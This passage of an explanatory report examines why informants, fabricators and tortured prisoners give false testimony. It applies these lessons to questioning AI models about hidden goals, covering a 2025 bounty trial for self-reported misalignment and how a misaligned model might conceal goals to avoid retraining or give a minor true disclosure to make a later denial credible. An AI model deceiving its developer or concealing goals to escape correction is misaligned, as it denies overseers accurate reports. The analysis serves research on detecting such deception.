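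The deputies gave White a suspect's surname and the use of a jail telephone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Review of Murder Cases Is Ordered*, he called the jail's reception centre posing as a bail bondsman and learned the man's first name, the charge and the court. Posing as a prosecutor, he called the district attorney's records office and learned who was handling the case and when the crime had happened. The homicide squad, believing he was a sheriff's sergeant, told him the victim's name.

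White then called the prosecutor on the case, posing as a police sergeant who needed details of the murder to test whether his informants were telling the truth about it. The prosecutor gave him the details. Finally, posing as a prosecutor again, White asked a bailiff to bring him and the suspect to the same courthouse, where they would have shared a holding cell. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that all of this took less than an hour.

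White had described the practice in open court in December 1987, but the prosecutor who heard him did not report it because he did not believe White, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jail Informer First Told of Scam in '87* (1988). At the demonstration White said he had only watched others do it, but he later claimed to have lied under oath 12 times. That figure depends on the word of a self-described perjurer. The telephone calls were better evidence because they worked in front of witnesses.

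### What the grand jury found

A Los Angeles County grand jury spent a year investigating the use of informants and heard 120 witnesses. Informants had testified in 150 to 250 cases from 1979 to 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Criticizes D.A. on Informants* (1990). The jury concluded that the district attorney's office had deliberately failed to stop the misuse of informants' testimony.

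Prosecutors often gave informants their rewards after the trial, so jurors never heard about them. From 1986, junior staff asked for a central index recording each informant's offers to testify and past reliability. Senior managers refused because they worried that they might have to show it to the defence. One manager testified that an index might also expose a "fairly common practice" of placing informants next to suspects when the evidence was thin. In a case described in the Los Angeles Times' *Authorities Go Fishing for Jailhouse Confessions* (1990), a detective had a suspect who had stayed silent moved into the informants' section, and within days had four reports of a confession.

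Some informants also said that officials had asked them to lie. The jury could not decide whether to believe this, because five of the six informants who testified before it admitted perjury or giving false information. It found either conclusion disturbing, since prosecutors had relied on terrible witnesses if the informants were lying, and officials had committed serious misconduct if the informants were telling the truth.

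The office had never prosecuted an informant for perjury. Covey writes in *Abolishing Jailhouse Snitch Testimony* that the only people prosecuted for perjury after the inquiry were White and one other grand jury witness, both of whom had helped to expose the system. An informant who had lied was therefore safer keeping quiet about it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Limited use of jail informants urged* reports that the office dramatically reduced its use of jailhouse informants, and Covey says it adopted strict controls. But the jury's broader reforms, including a central database, did not follow, according to ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals*.

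### Informants in wrongful convictions

Estimates of how often informants contribute to wrongful convictions vary because researchers count different cases and different kinds of informant. The Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015) gives figures from the National Registry of Exonerations. Heath, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes the Snitch Recants*, examined the first 375 DNA exonerations collected by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. They also cite an earlier study of 250 DNA exonerations, and Covey cites a study of death-row cases.

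| Cases examined | Witnesses counted | Share of cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,567 US exonerations, 1989 to March 2015 | Jailhouse informants | 8% (119) | Wrongful Convictions Blog |
| Murder exonerations among these | Jailhouse informants | 15% | Wrongful Convictions Blog |
| Death-penalty exonerations among these | Jailhouse informants | 23% | Wrongful Convictions Blog |
| 375 DNA exonerations | Jailhouse informants | 15% (55) | Heath and colleagues |
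| 250 DNA exonerations | Jailhouse informants | 11% (28) | Heath and colleagues |
| The same 250 | Informants of any kind, including alleged accomplices | 21% (52) | Heath and colleagues |
| 111 death-row exonerations | Informants, and killers diverting suspicion from themselves | 45.9% | Covey |

The last figure is the most likely to mislead. Mecikalski, Street and colleagues attribute all of it to jailhouse informants in *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses*, but Covey's description of the study shows that it also counted real killers who blamed someone else.

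In the newest figures, jailhouse informant testimony was involved in about 7% of all exonerations and 15% of murder exonerations, according to Hoodline's *Indiana Snitch Showdown, Legal Insiders Push Crackdown On Jailhouse Testimony* (2026). Hoodline labels the article AI-assisted and does not give the number of cases behind the percentages, but the percentages are close to the 2015 figures.

As with false confessions, these shares don't show how often informants lie, because an informant who helps convict a guilty person never appears in an exoneration database.

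Heath and colleagues also found that in 13 of the 55 cases (24%), at least one jailhouse informant later took back his testimony. DNA had shown that all 55 defendants were innocent, so the informants in the other 42 cases were also wrong but, as far as the databases show, never said so. The fact that an informant sticks to his story is therefore weak evidence that it is true. In seven of the 55 cases, the informant's word was the only evidence supporting the conviction.

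An informant's retraction can be unreliable too. In Mississippi, prosecutors tried Curtis Flowers six times for the murder of four people at a furniture shop. At the second trial a fellow inmate, Odell Hallmon, testified for the defence that he had persuaded his sister to lie about seeing Flowers. At all the later trials he testified for the prosecution that Flowers had confessed to him. Years later he admitted that he had invented the confession. The state dropped the charges in 2020. Mecikalski and colleagues report that all three informants in the case said the prosecution had offered them incentives.

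### Disclosure, registers, hearings and abolition

American prosecutors may lawfully reward witnesses with leniency. In 1998 three federal appeal judges ruled that this broke a law against paying for testimony, but the full court reversed them the next year, reasoning that the law did not apply to the government. Prosecutors must, however, disclose their promises. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard that the main witness against the defendant had been promised leniency.

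Prosecutors can easily avoid this duty by making no promise, because they then have none to disclose. Informants still know from experience that helping usually brings a reward. Heath and colleagues cite a study of trial transcripts from cases in which DNA later cleared the defendant, where only 12.5% of the informants admitted receiving an incentive. In their own cases, they found signs of a deal in 51%. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that juries often don't hear about rewards. Even when they do, experiments with mock jurors suggest that they may not discount the testimony.

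A register of past testimony can expose informants who testify repeatedly. A cellmate who claims to have heard a dozen confessions is more likely to be inventing them for reward than one who reports only one. Most of the informants in those transcripts were not asked about earlier cases, and one prosecutor even argued that his witness must be reliable because he had testified so often. In 2017 Texas began to require district attorneys to track informants and to disclose to the defence their criminal histories and any benefits they had received in any case, The Texas Tribune (2017) reports. Connecticut passed a law in 2019 creating a statewide tracking system, according to the Yale Daily News (2019), and Maryland followed.

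Illinois also requires a reliability hearing, in which a judge examines the informant before trial and can keep him from testifying. Hoodline reports that campaigners in Indiana want a similar rule. The hearing's value depends on the information the judge receives, so it works best alongside a register.

Covey considers all of this inadequate and proposes a ban on such testimony. He argues that prisoners have an overwhelming motive to lie, that an invented confession is easy to produce and almost impossible to disprove, and that jurors believe informants anyway. Cross-examination has often failed to expose their lies, and prosecutors who depend on informants have little reason to punish them for lying. He would allow the testimony only when an electronic recording or equally reliable evidence supports it.

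A ban would also exclude informants who are telling the truth. The Los Angeles grand jury declined to recommend a ban and cited the Manson family murders, in which a jailhouse informant provided the first breakthrough. But Covey's proposed ban covers only testimony at trial. Police could still use an informant's tip to look for independent evidence, which is roughly how the Manson informant helped. Covey's proposal seems right for cases that would otherwise depend on the informant's word.

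The recording exception would be much easier to satisfy with AI models. If one model reports that another has admitted to a hidden goal, the developer can usually read the exchange in its logs instead of relying on the report. It can also see whether the reporting model suggested the admission. The admission could still be false, even if the logs confirm that the second model made it.

### Paper mills and imaginary agents

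Intelligence services buy information that no court will test. After the Second World War, American officers in Europe were eager for information from behind Soviet lines. Refugees and émigré groups badly needed money, and some set up what the officers called paper mills, which turned rumours, newspaper stories and inventions into reports from supposed secret agents. *Legacy of Ashes* (2007), Tim Weiner's history of the CIA, says that Richard Helms, later the agency's director, judged at least half of its files on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to be false.

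A paper mill could sell the same fabricated report to several intelligence services. If the services compared notes without revealing their sources, their reports would seem to confirm one another. The services also had difficulty checking reports because they had few people of their own in the places described.

During the last part of the Second World War, Virgilio Scattolini, a writer in Rome, sold American intelligence what he claimed were secret documents from the Vatican. One described a meeting he had invented between the Japanese ambassador there and Myron Taylor, President Roosevelt's envoy to the pope. The Americans were able to check this with Taylor, who said that the meeting had never happened.

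Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated the Nazis, invented intelligence for a different reason. British officials turned down his offer to spy for them, so in 1941 he persuaded German intelligence to take him on and send him to England. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports about Britain using a guidebook and a railway timetable. He had never been to Britain, and his reports contained mistakes, such as the claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine.

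In 1942 the British brought him to London, where he and his MI5 case officer expanded his network to 27 imaginary agents. One in Liverpool would have been expected to notice a fleet leaving, so they told the Germans he had fallen ill and died, and the Germans agreed to support his widow. According to MI5, Germany paid the network about $340,000 during the war.

Pujol's reports contained a good deal of truth. On the night of the Normandy landings in June 1944, he tried to send a genuine warning, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days later he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. They kept large forces there to meet it and awarded him the Iron Cross.

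Pujol found the money useful, but he would have deceived the Germans without it. A misaligned AI could also have a reason to mislead its developer that doesn't depend on being rewarded. It might reveal a real but minor flaw to make a later denial more convincing, and a developer that rewarded accurate reports would reward that disclosure.

### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on a secret project to produce biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries. A useful informant could expect help with an asylum claim. Curveball may also have had a political motive, since he told The Guardian in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

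A US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, examined the case in its 2005 report. The Germans questioned Curveball themselves and refused to let American officers do so, saying he disliked Americans. They passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency made no serious attempt to check whether he was reliable. The analysts who relied on Curveball had therefore never met him, and could not question him and see how he responded.

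Several people did raise doubts:

- An American who met Curveball briefly in 2000 thought he had a hangover. The man was also surprised to hear him speak English, because the Germans had said he could not.
- In 2002 another allied service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator, although it still thought that much of his information was true.
- That autumn, by the account of a senior CIA officer, a German official warned him that Curveball might be making things up. The CIA's director and deputy director later said that this warning had not reached them.
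- Satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball said the lorries drove in and out. Analysts explained the wall away as a possible Iraqi deception.

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, prepared to tell the United Nations about the mobile laboratories as part of the case for war. The American who had met Curveball saw a draft of the speech and objected. A CIA colleague replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said.

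Powell told the Security Council that four sources supported the claim. The commission found that American intelligence had relied almost entirely on Curveball. The others contributed little, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator in May 2002. It failed to withdraw his report, so his story stayed in circulation and appeared to support Curveball's. Curveball's 100 reports probably also made the evidence look stronger, although they all came from one man.

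Bayes' rule shows how much the independence of sources matters. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 19, or 5%, and each source is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Four independent sources would raise the odds to 81 to 19, or 81%, because each multiplies them by three. If all four reports come from one person, the odds rise only to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

After the invasion, investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. They learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started on the project. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the contradictions, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. Curveball had described the kind of hidden programme that analysts already expected to find. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their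 conclusions, but it said they had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt.

### When lying pays

For a source who cares only about the reward and the risk of punishment, lying is better than staying silent if

R × b > P × c

where R is the value of the reward, b is the chance that the buyer believes the lie, P is the cost of the penalty and c is the chance of being caught and punished.

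Suppose an informant hopes to cut two years from his sentence by lying, has a one in four chance of being believed, and would serve four more years if punished for perjury. On average, the lie would save him half a year (2 × 0.25). To deter him, the chance of punishment would have to be above 12.5%, because 4 × 0.125 is also half a year. In Los Angeles that chance was close to zero, so a longer sentence for perjury would have added little deterrence.

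The buyer can change b and c by choosing what to pay for. In the invented example below, the reward is 100 and the penalty is 50. An honest source in the table has true information to sell and is never penalized.

| The buyer pays for | Chance the liar is paid | Chance the liar is punished | Liar's average gain | Honest source's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement | 100% | 5% | 97.5 | 100 |
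| A statement that fits the buyer's theory | 80% | 5% | 77.5 | 50 |
| Information that proves true | 10% | 50% | −15 | 70 |

Rewarding statements attracts both liars and honest sources. Heath and colleagues describe the case of Freddie Joe Lawrence, who was in a Montana jail for a traffic violation. He implicated another man in a murder and asked for a transfer to a different jail, then recanted once he had moved. Police pursued the lead anyway, and Lawrence and the man he had implicated both spent 24 years in prison for a crime neither had committed.

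Paying for statements that fit a theory can be worse, because it may reward liars more than honest sources. A liar can find out what the buyer expects and say it, while an honest source is limited to facts that may disappoint the buyer. For example, an Iraqi engineer who truthfully said he knew of no mobile laboratories would have had little to offer.

Paying for information that proves true makes lying a bad bet in the table, but some honest sources can't prove what they know, so honest sources gain 70 on average instead of 100. A model with a misaligned goal it has never acted on couldn't prove that it has the goal. The buyer also needs to check the information by a method the source can't influence. White's prosecutor gave an informant the answers while thinking he was helping a police sergeant test informants.

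If an AI developer offers a reward for admissions, an aligned model has nothing to admit and could earn the reward only by lying, while a misaligned model could earn it by telling the truth. The model could easily find out what the buyer expects, because its training data probably includes published research on deceptive AI, which it could use as an informant uses newspaper cuttings. It is much less clear whether a model values the reward at all. If it doesn't, R is zero and the offer gives the model no motive to lie or to come forward.

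### A bounty for misaligned models

The trial of a bounty for self-reports, mentioned earlier, took place in May 2025. Its two organisers told several models that they would divide a $100 prize pool among those that reported their own misalignment, based on how important and compelling each model's evidence was compared with the others'. Evidence of scheming, or of anything human researchers did not already know, would score higher, and an exceptional report could earn much more than $100.

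The organisers ran each model five times. In each run, the model could think without a time limit before submitting an answer in three parts: whether it was misaligned, the evidence, and how the organisers should spend its reward.

Most models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reported that they were not misaligned, but two of Google's models reported that they were. Gemini 2.0 Flash made one paid report, that users could prompt it to produce biased content. Gemini 2.5 Pro made five, including reports that it hallucinated and could write propaganda. The organisers accepted all six reports as valid but minor and divided the money equally.

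The organisers also kept their side of the bargain. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for donations to AI alignment research and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute three times, so the organisers donated there. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for tests of its own biases, and they ran one. The model preferred stereotyped sentences 68% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

That result gives some support to Flash's admission, but the organisers did not report the same test for the models that had denied being misaligned. Those models may be just as biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro's admission that it hallucinated was no more informative, since nearly any language model could truthfully say the same. Paying for true information can still be useless if the information is already common knowledge.

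The models may also have used different definitions of "misalignment". Claude Opus 4 acknowledged that it might make mistakes and have unintended biases, but called these imperfections rather than misalignment. The organisers suggested that Google's competitors might train their models on a narrower definition, in which case the models gave different answers about much the same flaws.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's most interesting report was about the bounty itself. It described choosing evidence to win the reward as a subtle form of scheming, and warned that bounties could produce many reports written to persuade. The organisers pointed out that they had offered extra money for evidence of scheming, so this admission may itself have been a way to earn more. But the prompt described the incentive, and a model could write about it without being motivated by the money. Claude Sonnet 4 also mentioned the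 incentive and offered its refusal to invent a flaw as a sign that it was aligned, though a scheming model could have written the same thing.

The trial can't show whether the money made any difference, because it had no comparison group of models asked the same question without an offer. In preliminary tests, the organisers told the models that the reward was not real, and the answers seemed similar, which hints that the money did not matter much. However, they also asked the models to behave as they would if the reward were real, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered the same way even if it cared about money.

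Five runs per model are also very few, because a model that admitted misalignment 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no admission in five independent runs. Nobody knew which models, if any, had hidden goals, so the results don't help estimate the likelihood ratio.

A better test would use model organisms with a known hidden flaw alongside versions without it, and would vary the offer at random. Some runs would offer no reward, a small one or a large one for an admission, and others would offer the same rewards for a convincing denial. If admissions became more common when they were rewarded and less common when denials were rewarded, the offer would be influencing the answers. Researchers could then check whether it produced more true admissions from the flawed models or more false ones from the models without the flaw.

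Even if an offer of payment had a clear effect, the cause would be uncertain. The model might want what the money could buy, or it might have learned from human writing that people tend to accept offers. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by changing how the reward would be used, for example by promising to spend it on something the model had earlier said it did not want. The offer should then have less effect on a model pursuing its own aims, but it might work as before on one imitating a person taking a deal. The model would also have to believe the offer, and in the 2025 trial the models could not check that anyone would pay.

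## What torture yields as information

Torture gives prisoners a reason to talk whether or not they know anything. A prisoner who doesn't know where a bomb is can try to stop the pain by inventing a location. The Roman jurist Ulpian warned that torture might produce untruthful evidence for this reason, as Baliga and Ely note in *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016). The accusatory interrogations described earlier create a milder form of the same problem.

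The problem is smaller if the questioner can check the answer, for instance by searching the address the prisoner gives. Baliga and Ely, two economists at Northwestern University, worked out that torture would yield surprisingly little information even in this favourable case.

### The commitment problem

In their model, the questioner doesn't know whether a suspect has any information. In each session he demands information, and he tortures the suspect only if the suspect refuses. Torture has downsides for the questioner too, because he may find it repugnant, risk prosecution or lose time he could spend on another suspect.

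Suppose first that the questioner can bind himself to a complete plan. He demands an amount of information y and threatens a silent suspect with just enough torture to make talking the better choice. His average net gain per suspect is

y × [p − (1 − p) × c / s]

where p is the probability that the suspect is informed, s is what a session of torture costs the suspect and c is what it costs the questioner. The second term is there because he has to carry out the threat against every suspect who knows nothing.

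In an invented example, 60 of 100 suspects each hold ten units of information and the other 40 hold none. Each session of torture is as bad for the suspect as giving up one unit, and as bad for the questioner as losing half a unit. An attack is due after ten sessions. If the questioner can commit to torturing silent suspects in all ten, the 60 informed suspects reveal all 600 units. Torturing the other 40 is as bad for the questioner as losing 200 units, so the net gain is 400.

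A real questioner decides after each session whether to continue, which undermines the plan. He can't credibly promise to stop after a true answer, because the answer proves that the suspect is worth questioning further. He also can't credibly threaten to continue for long after silence, because the longer a suspect holds out, the more likely it is that he knows nothing. Both problems give an informed suspect a reason to stay silent. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote gives much the same advice, warning prisoners that revealing a little will only intensify the torture.

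In the example, the questioner does best to wait until two sessions remain. A suspect who talks in the first of these must give up one unit in each. If all 60 informed suspects talked at once, the questioner would know that the silent ones were uninformed and would stop. But then informed suspects would rather endure one session in silence than give up two units, so nobody would talk.

The outcome has to lie in between. In the first session, 40 of the informed suspects talk and 20 stay silent, along with the 40 who know nothing. This leaves just enough informed suspects among the silent to make a last session worthwhile, since the 20 units they will give up equal what the questioner loses by torturing the other 40. The questioner gets 80 units from those who talked early and 20 from those who talked late.

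| The questioner can commit to | Information obtained | Cost of the torture | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sessions | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| One session at a time | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Half a session at a time | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Even if each informed suspect held 1,000 units instead of ten, the questioner would still get only 100 in total. The last row shows why more frequent decisions reduce the value of torture. Each session is shorter and therefore a weaker threat, but the number of sessions he is willing to carry out stays the same. As the time between decisions approaches zero, the value of torture does too.

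### Which assumptions matter

The model assumes that the questioner can verify information, which makes torture look more useful than it is when answers are hard to check. Under that assumption, a false answer helps a suspect no more than silence, so a suspect who knows nothing gains nothing by inventing one. If checking takes months, a lie can bring relief, and the questioner may act on it.

The questioner's threat to continue is hard to believe because he would prefer not to carry it out. A sadist's threat would be believable, and informed suspects might tell him everything. However, he would also torture people when there was nothing to learn, and one who enjoyed it enough wouldn't bother to ask for information. His employer could also stop him once a suspect stayed silent, which would make his threat hard to believe again.

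The model also depends on the suspect being able to reveal information piece by piece. If only a complete code will disarm the bomb, short sessions yield nothing, because the suspect would rather endure the last session than give up the code.

Harsher methods can also backfire when there is a deadline. A suspect might reveal a little information to avoid being kept awake, but not if he expects his questioner to respond by switching to waterboarding (simulated drowning).

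Paying for information avoids much of the problem with torture. Baliga and Ely show that if torture is illegal, a questioner can buy information in small instalments even though he can't commit to future payments. He pays only for verified information, so a suspect who knows nothing can't sell him anything. But if torture remains available, the questioner will prefer to threaten a suspect who has started talking, since he pays nothing if the threat works. The suspect can foresee this, so the offer of money loses its appeal.

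*Torture Is Not a Game*, a reply to another researcher's similar model, rejects this kind of analysis altogether. It calls it dubious to treat torture mainly as a strategic interaction between two players and warns that officials might use such models to perfect torture. A prisoner in pain may well be unable to calculate as the model requires, which is a good reason not to take its exact quantities seriously. But the two broken promises don't depend on those quantities, because a prisoner can suspect that talking will lead to more questions without calculating anything.

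### Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi

Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi was a Libyan whom American officials considered a senior al-Qaeda figure. After his capture in Pakistan in November 2001, he said that Iraq had agreed to train two al-Qaeda associates in chemical or biological weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) traces the history of this claim.

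The Defense Intelligence Agency had failed to check Curveball's story, but it doubted al-Libi's almost immediately. In February 2002 its analysts noted that he could not identify the Iraqis involved, the materials or the place. They thought he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose, perhaps by describing "scenarios" that he knew would hold their interest. They also doubted that Saddam Hussein's secular government would help a group it could not control.

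The CIA nevertheless relied heavily on al-Libi's claim. In January 2003 it called his report credible but noted that he was in no position to know whether any training had taken place. The next month its director, George Tenet, told an open Senate hearing that Iraq had trained two al-Qaeda associates in "poisons and gases", without mentioning that doubt. Colin Powell also included the charge in his speech to the United Nations, as Levin (2005), a Democratic senator, later complained.

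Al-Libi withdrew the claim in January 2004. He told the CIA that American questioners had threatened to hand him over to another country and had made him sit on a cold floor for 15 minutes. He said he then decided to invent whatever they wanted. He even claimed to be a member of al-Qaeda, which he now denied, and his treatment improved.

According to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, the Americans handed him over to Egypt anyway. Interrogators there told him that 3,000 people had sat in the chair before him and that all of them had confessed, presumably to convince him that resistance was useless. If everyone confesses in that chair, including the innocent, a confession made there is worthless as evidence.

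Al-Libi said that when his interrogators asked about al-Qaeda's links with Iraq, he knew nothing and struggled to think of a story. They shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for some 17 hours and then punched him for 15 minutes. He told them that three al-Qaeda members had gone to Iraq to learn about nuclear weapons, using the names of real people so that he could remember the details. This pleased them, and they gave him food. Days later they asked about biological weapons. He did not understand the term and could not invent an answer, so they beat him again.

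If this account is true, al-Libi was treated worse because he didn't know enough to lie well. But the account is his own, he admitted that he had lied repeatedly, and the foreign government denied using any pressure. A CIA officer told the Senate committee that the agency believed al-Libi had fabricated information but could not tell which parts of his original statements or his retraction were true.

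The better evidence against the original claim comes from other sources. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the training had happened, and former Iraqi officials said Saddam had refused al-Qaeda's requests for help. The early doubts also didn't depend on his retraction, since the first report was obviously missing details.

### The CIA programme

A single case can't show how often coercion produces false information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) covers more cases, drawing on more than six million pages of CIA records. The CIA held at least 119 people in the programme and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. These included waterboarding, slamming prisoners against a wall and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours.

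The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques" were not an effective way to get accurate information or cooperation. Seven of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them produced no intelligence while in CIA custody. Several detainees invented information during or after the techniques, including information about the threats that most concerned the agency. Other detainees gave significant accurate information before the techniques began or without undergoing them.

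The figure of seven means that 32 of the 39 detainees did produce some intelligence, but it does not show that the techniques were the reason. The CIA usually began using them as soon as a detainee arrived, so it seldom found out what he would have revealed under ordinary questioning. The figure also does not show whether the seven were withholding information or had none.

The committee's review of specific claimed successes is more persuasive. It examined 20 of the most prominent cases in which the CIA credited the techniques with stopping a plot or capturing a terrorist, and found every claim wrong in some fundamental way. In some cases, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said during or after the techniques. In the rest, the government already had the information from other sources, or the detainee had provided it before the techniques began. The CIA had used these examples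 to defend the programme, so they should have been among its best.

John Brennan, the CIA's director when the committee published its findings, disagreed. He said that interrogations of detainees who underwent the techniques had produced intelligence that helped to stop attacks and save lives, according to Good Morning America. But the CIA (2014) admitted that the programme had shortcomings and that the agency had made mistakes, and Roll Call's *CIA Director* (2014) reports that Brennan called the causal link between the techniques and the useful information "unknowable". That uncertainty weakens the case for the techniques, because the CIA had justified them as necessary to obtain otherwise unavailable information.

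Six Republican members of the committee maintained in a minority view that the techniques had led to useful intelligence in important cases, including the capture of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014) quotes them complaining that the study was politically motivated and agreeing with Brennan's earlier description of it as a "prosecutor's brief".

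The committee's staff did not interview CIA officials for the study, partly because a criminal investigation was under way, although they used interviews that the agency's inspector general had already conducted. This weakens the study's evidence about what officials believed or intended. It matters less for the order of events, which the CIA's cables recorded at the time. That order can show that a detainee gave a piece of information before the techniques began, in which case the techniques can't have produced it.

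The CIA's own assessments had a conflict of interest. Two psychologists who helped design the techniques also conducted interrogations and assessed whether the programme worked, and their company received $81 million. Like the Texas investigators who depended on Henry Lee Lucas's confessions, they had a lot to lose from an unfavourable finding.

### Stress and memory

Extreme stress may impair the memory of even a prisoner who wants to tell the truth. At least five CIA detainees had disturbing hallucinations during prolonged sleep deprivation, and in at least two of those cases the agency continued to keep the detainee awake.

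Experimental evidence comes from American military survival training, from which the CIA adapted its techniques. Morgan and colleagues (2004) tested trainees a day after their release from a realistic mock captivity. The trainees were much worse at identifying an interrogator who had physically confronted them than one who had questioned them without force. But the study tested how well people form memories under stress, while a prisoner usually has to recall something he learned before his capture.

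Vrij, Meissner and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Perspectives on Interrogation*, reviewed the research and concluded that harsh methods are ineffective. They argue that such methods increase resistance and interfere with recall, and that they make lies harder to detect because a frightened person gives short answers with few details to check.

No researcher could ethically assign people at random to be tortured, so the review's conclusion about torture is inferred from findings in milder situations. People who say torture works also lack experimental evidence, and they have less indirect evidence for their claim.

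### Pressure on an AI

The commitment problem can arise whenever a true answer gives the questioner a reason to press harder, even without pain, so it could also affect the questioning of an AI. A developer that discovered one hidden goal would look for others and would probably want to retrain the model. A misaligned model that expected this would have little reason to believe a promise of gentle treatment.

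Offers of payment have the same problem. A developer that can retrain a model at will has less need to pay it once it has started to talk. Paying in instalments for verified evidence would require less trust, but it may not help with the first admission. A model may give away most of what it wanted to conceal just by admitting that it has a hidden goal, as a suspect does by revealing the code for a bomb.

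A developer can continue after a denial more easily than a torturer can, because asking a model another question takes almost no effort. In Baliga and Ely's model of torture, the threat to continue is more believable when continuing is easier, which encourages informed suspects to talk. But that result assumes that the questioner can recognise a false answer. If a developer can't, and keeps pressing until the model admits something, an aligned model is in the position al-Libi described, where no true answer will end the questioning.

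Promising to stop the questioning after a denial would protect an aligned model, but a misaligned one could lie to get the same result. The developer can't limit the promise to truthful denials without already knowing which ones are truthful. It could instead decide in advance how long the questioning will last and keep to that whatever the model answers, so that neither an admission nor a denial would end it sooner.

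All this assumes that a model cares about avoiding what the developer threatens. It is still unclear whether threats of retraining or deletion change what current models admit. Paul Heaton's threats did not change ChatGPT's answers, but that was one informal trial.

Researchers could test for the commitment problem with a model that has a known hidden goal. In some runs they would tell it that an admission will end the matter, and in others that it will lead to more questions and retraining. If the model believed what it was told and admitted the goal equally often in both cases, the expected consequences of an admission would probably not be the reason it stays silent.

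## How well people judge confessions and testimony

False confessions and invented testimony would do less harm if listeners could recognise them. American courts assume that ordinary people can. Judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour, and one legal scholar has written that "lie detecting is what our juries do best".

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of experiments in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 recorded statements lasting less than a minute, half of them lies. They did not have a lie detector, special training or a chance to check the facts.

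People judging whether statements were true or false were right 54% of the time on average, as mentioned earlier, barely better than guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, partly because they called more than half of all statements true.

A listener's opinion therefore adds very little to what is already known. In the invented example near the start of this report, an AI model had a 14% chance of being misaligned after making an admission. That chance would rise to about 15% if a reader of typical skill judged the admission truthful, and fall to about 12% if the reader judged it a lie.

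### Why lies are hard to see

Lying produces few reliable signs. A 2003 review by DePaulo and others examined 158 possible cues. According to *Deceptively simple*, a few, such as the pitch of the voice, differed between lies and truths, but the differences were tiny compared with the ordinary variation between people, and even within one person telling the truth. This made the cues almost useless for catching a liar.

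People around the world nevertheless expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo trace this stereotype to a double standard. People excuse their own lies and feel little shame about them, but they imagine that other liars must be tormented. Most liars don't look tormented, so people take them to be honest.

The stereotype also harms truthful people who are afraid that nobody will believe them. Judges who watched silent video thought that 54% of speakers with no special motive to be believed were truthful, but only 47% of those with such a motive. Whether the speakers were lying made little difference. Judges were also least accurate at detecting lies with silent video, at 50.5%, compared with 53% for sound alone and 54% for video with sound.

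### The assumption of truth

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains people's tendency to believe others with his truth-default theory. As *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* summarises it, most people are honest most of the time, so the benefits of believing them outweigh the harm of occasionally being deceived.

If 5% of the statements people hear are lies, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. Someone who tries to pick out the lies, with the accuracy that people show in experiments, will be right only about 60% of the time, because they'll reject so many truths. Believing everything leads to frequent mistakes only where lies are common, as they were among Los Angeles jail informants.

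Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival theory, in which people look for reliable cues and make an educated guess when they find none. They guess that the speaker is truthful because most communication is honest. The theories differ on whether people consider the possibility of a lie before dismissing it, but both imply that a listener with no other evidence will usually believe the speaker.

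Making people suspicious doesn't solve the problem. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* reports that, in an experiment Levine helped to run, warning people that they might be deceived reduced their bias towards belief but did not eliminate it. Stel and others found that making people distrustful made them worse at telling lies from truths, although Levine doubts that this result is robust. Trusting people don't seem to be worse at detecting lies than suspicious people. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* cites a large replication in which trusting people were more inclined to believe, so they made different mistakes but not more of them.

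### High stakes and skilled judges

Critics such as the psychologist Paul Ekman object that most laboratory lies are trivial. A murderer has much more to lose than a student lying about an opinion, and may find it harder to hide fear or guilt.

Bond and DePaulo found mixed evidence on whether lies are easier to detect when speakers are motivated to be believed. In 20 studies that deliberately varied this motivation, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect. But across all the studies, judges were about equally accurate whether speakers were motivated (53.9%) or not (53.4%).

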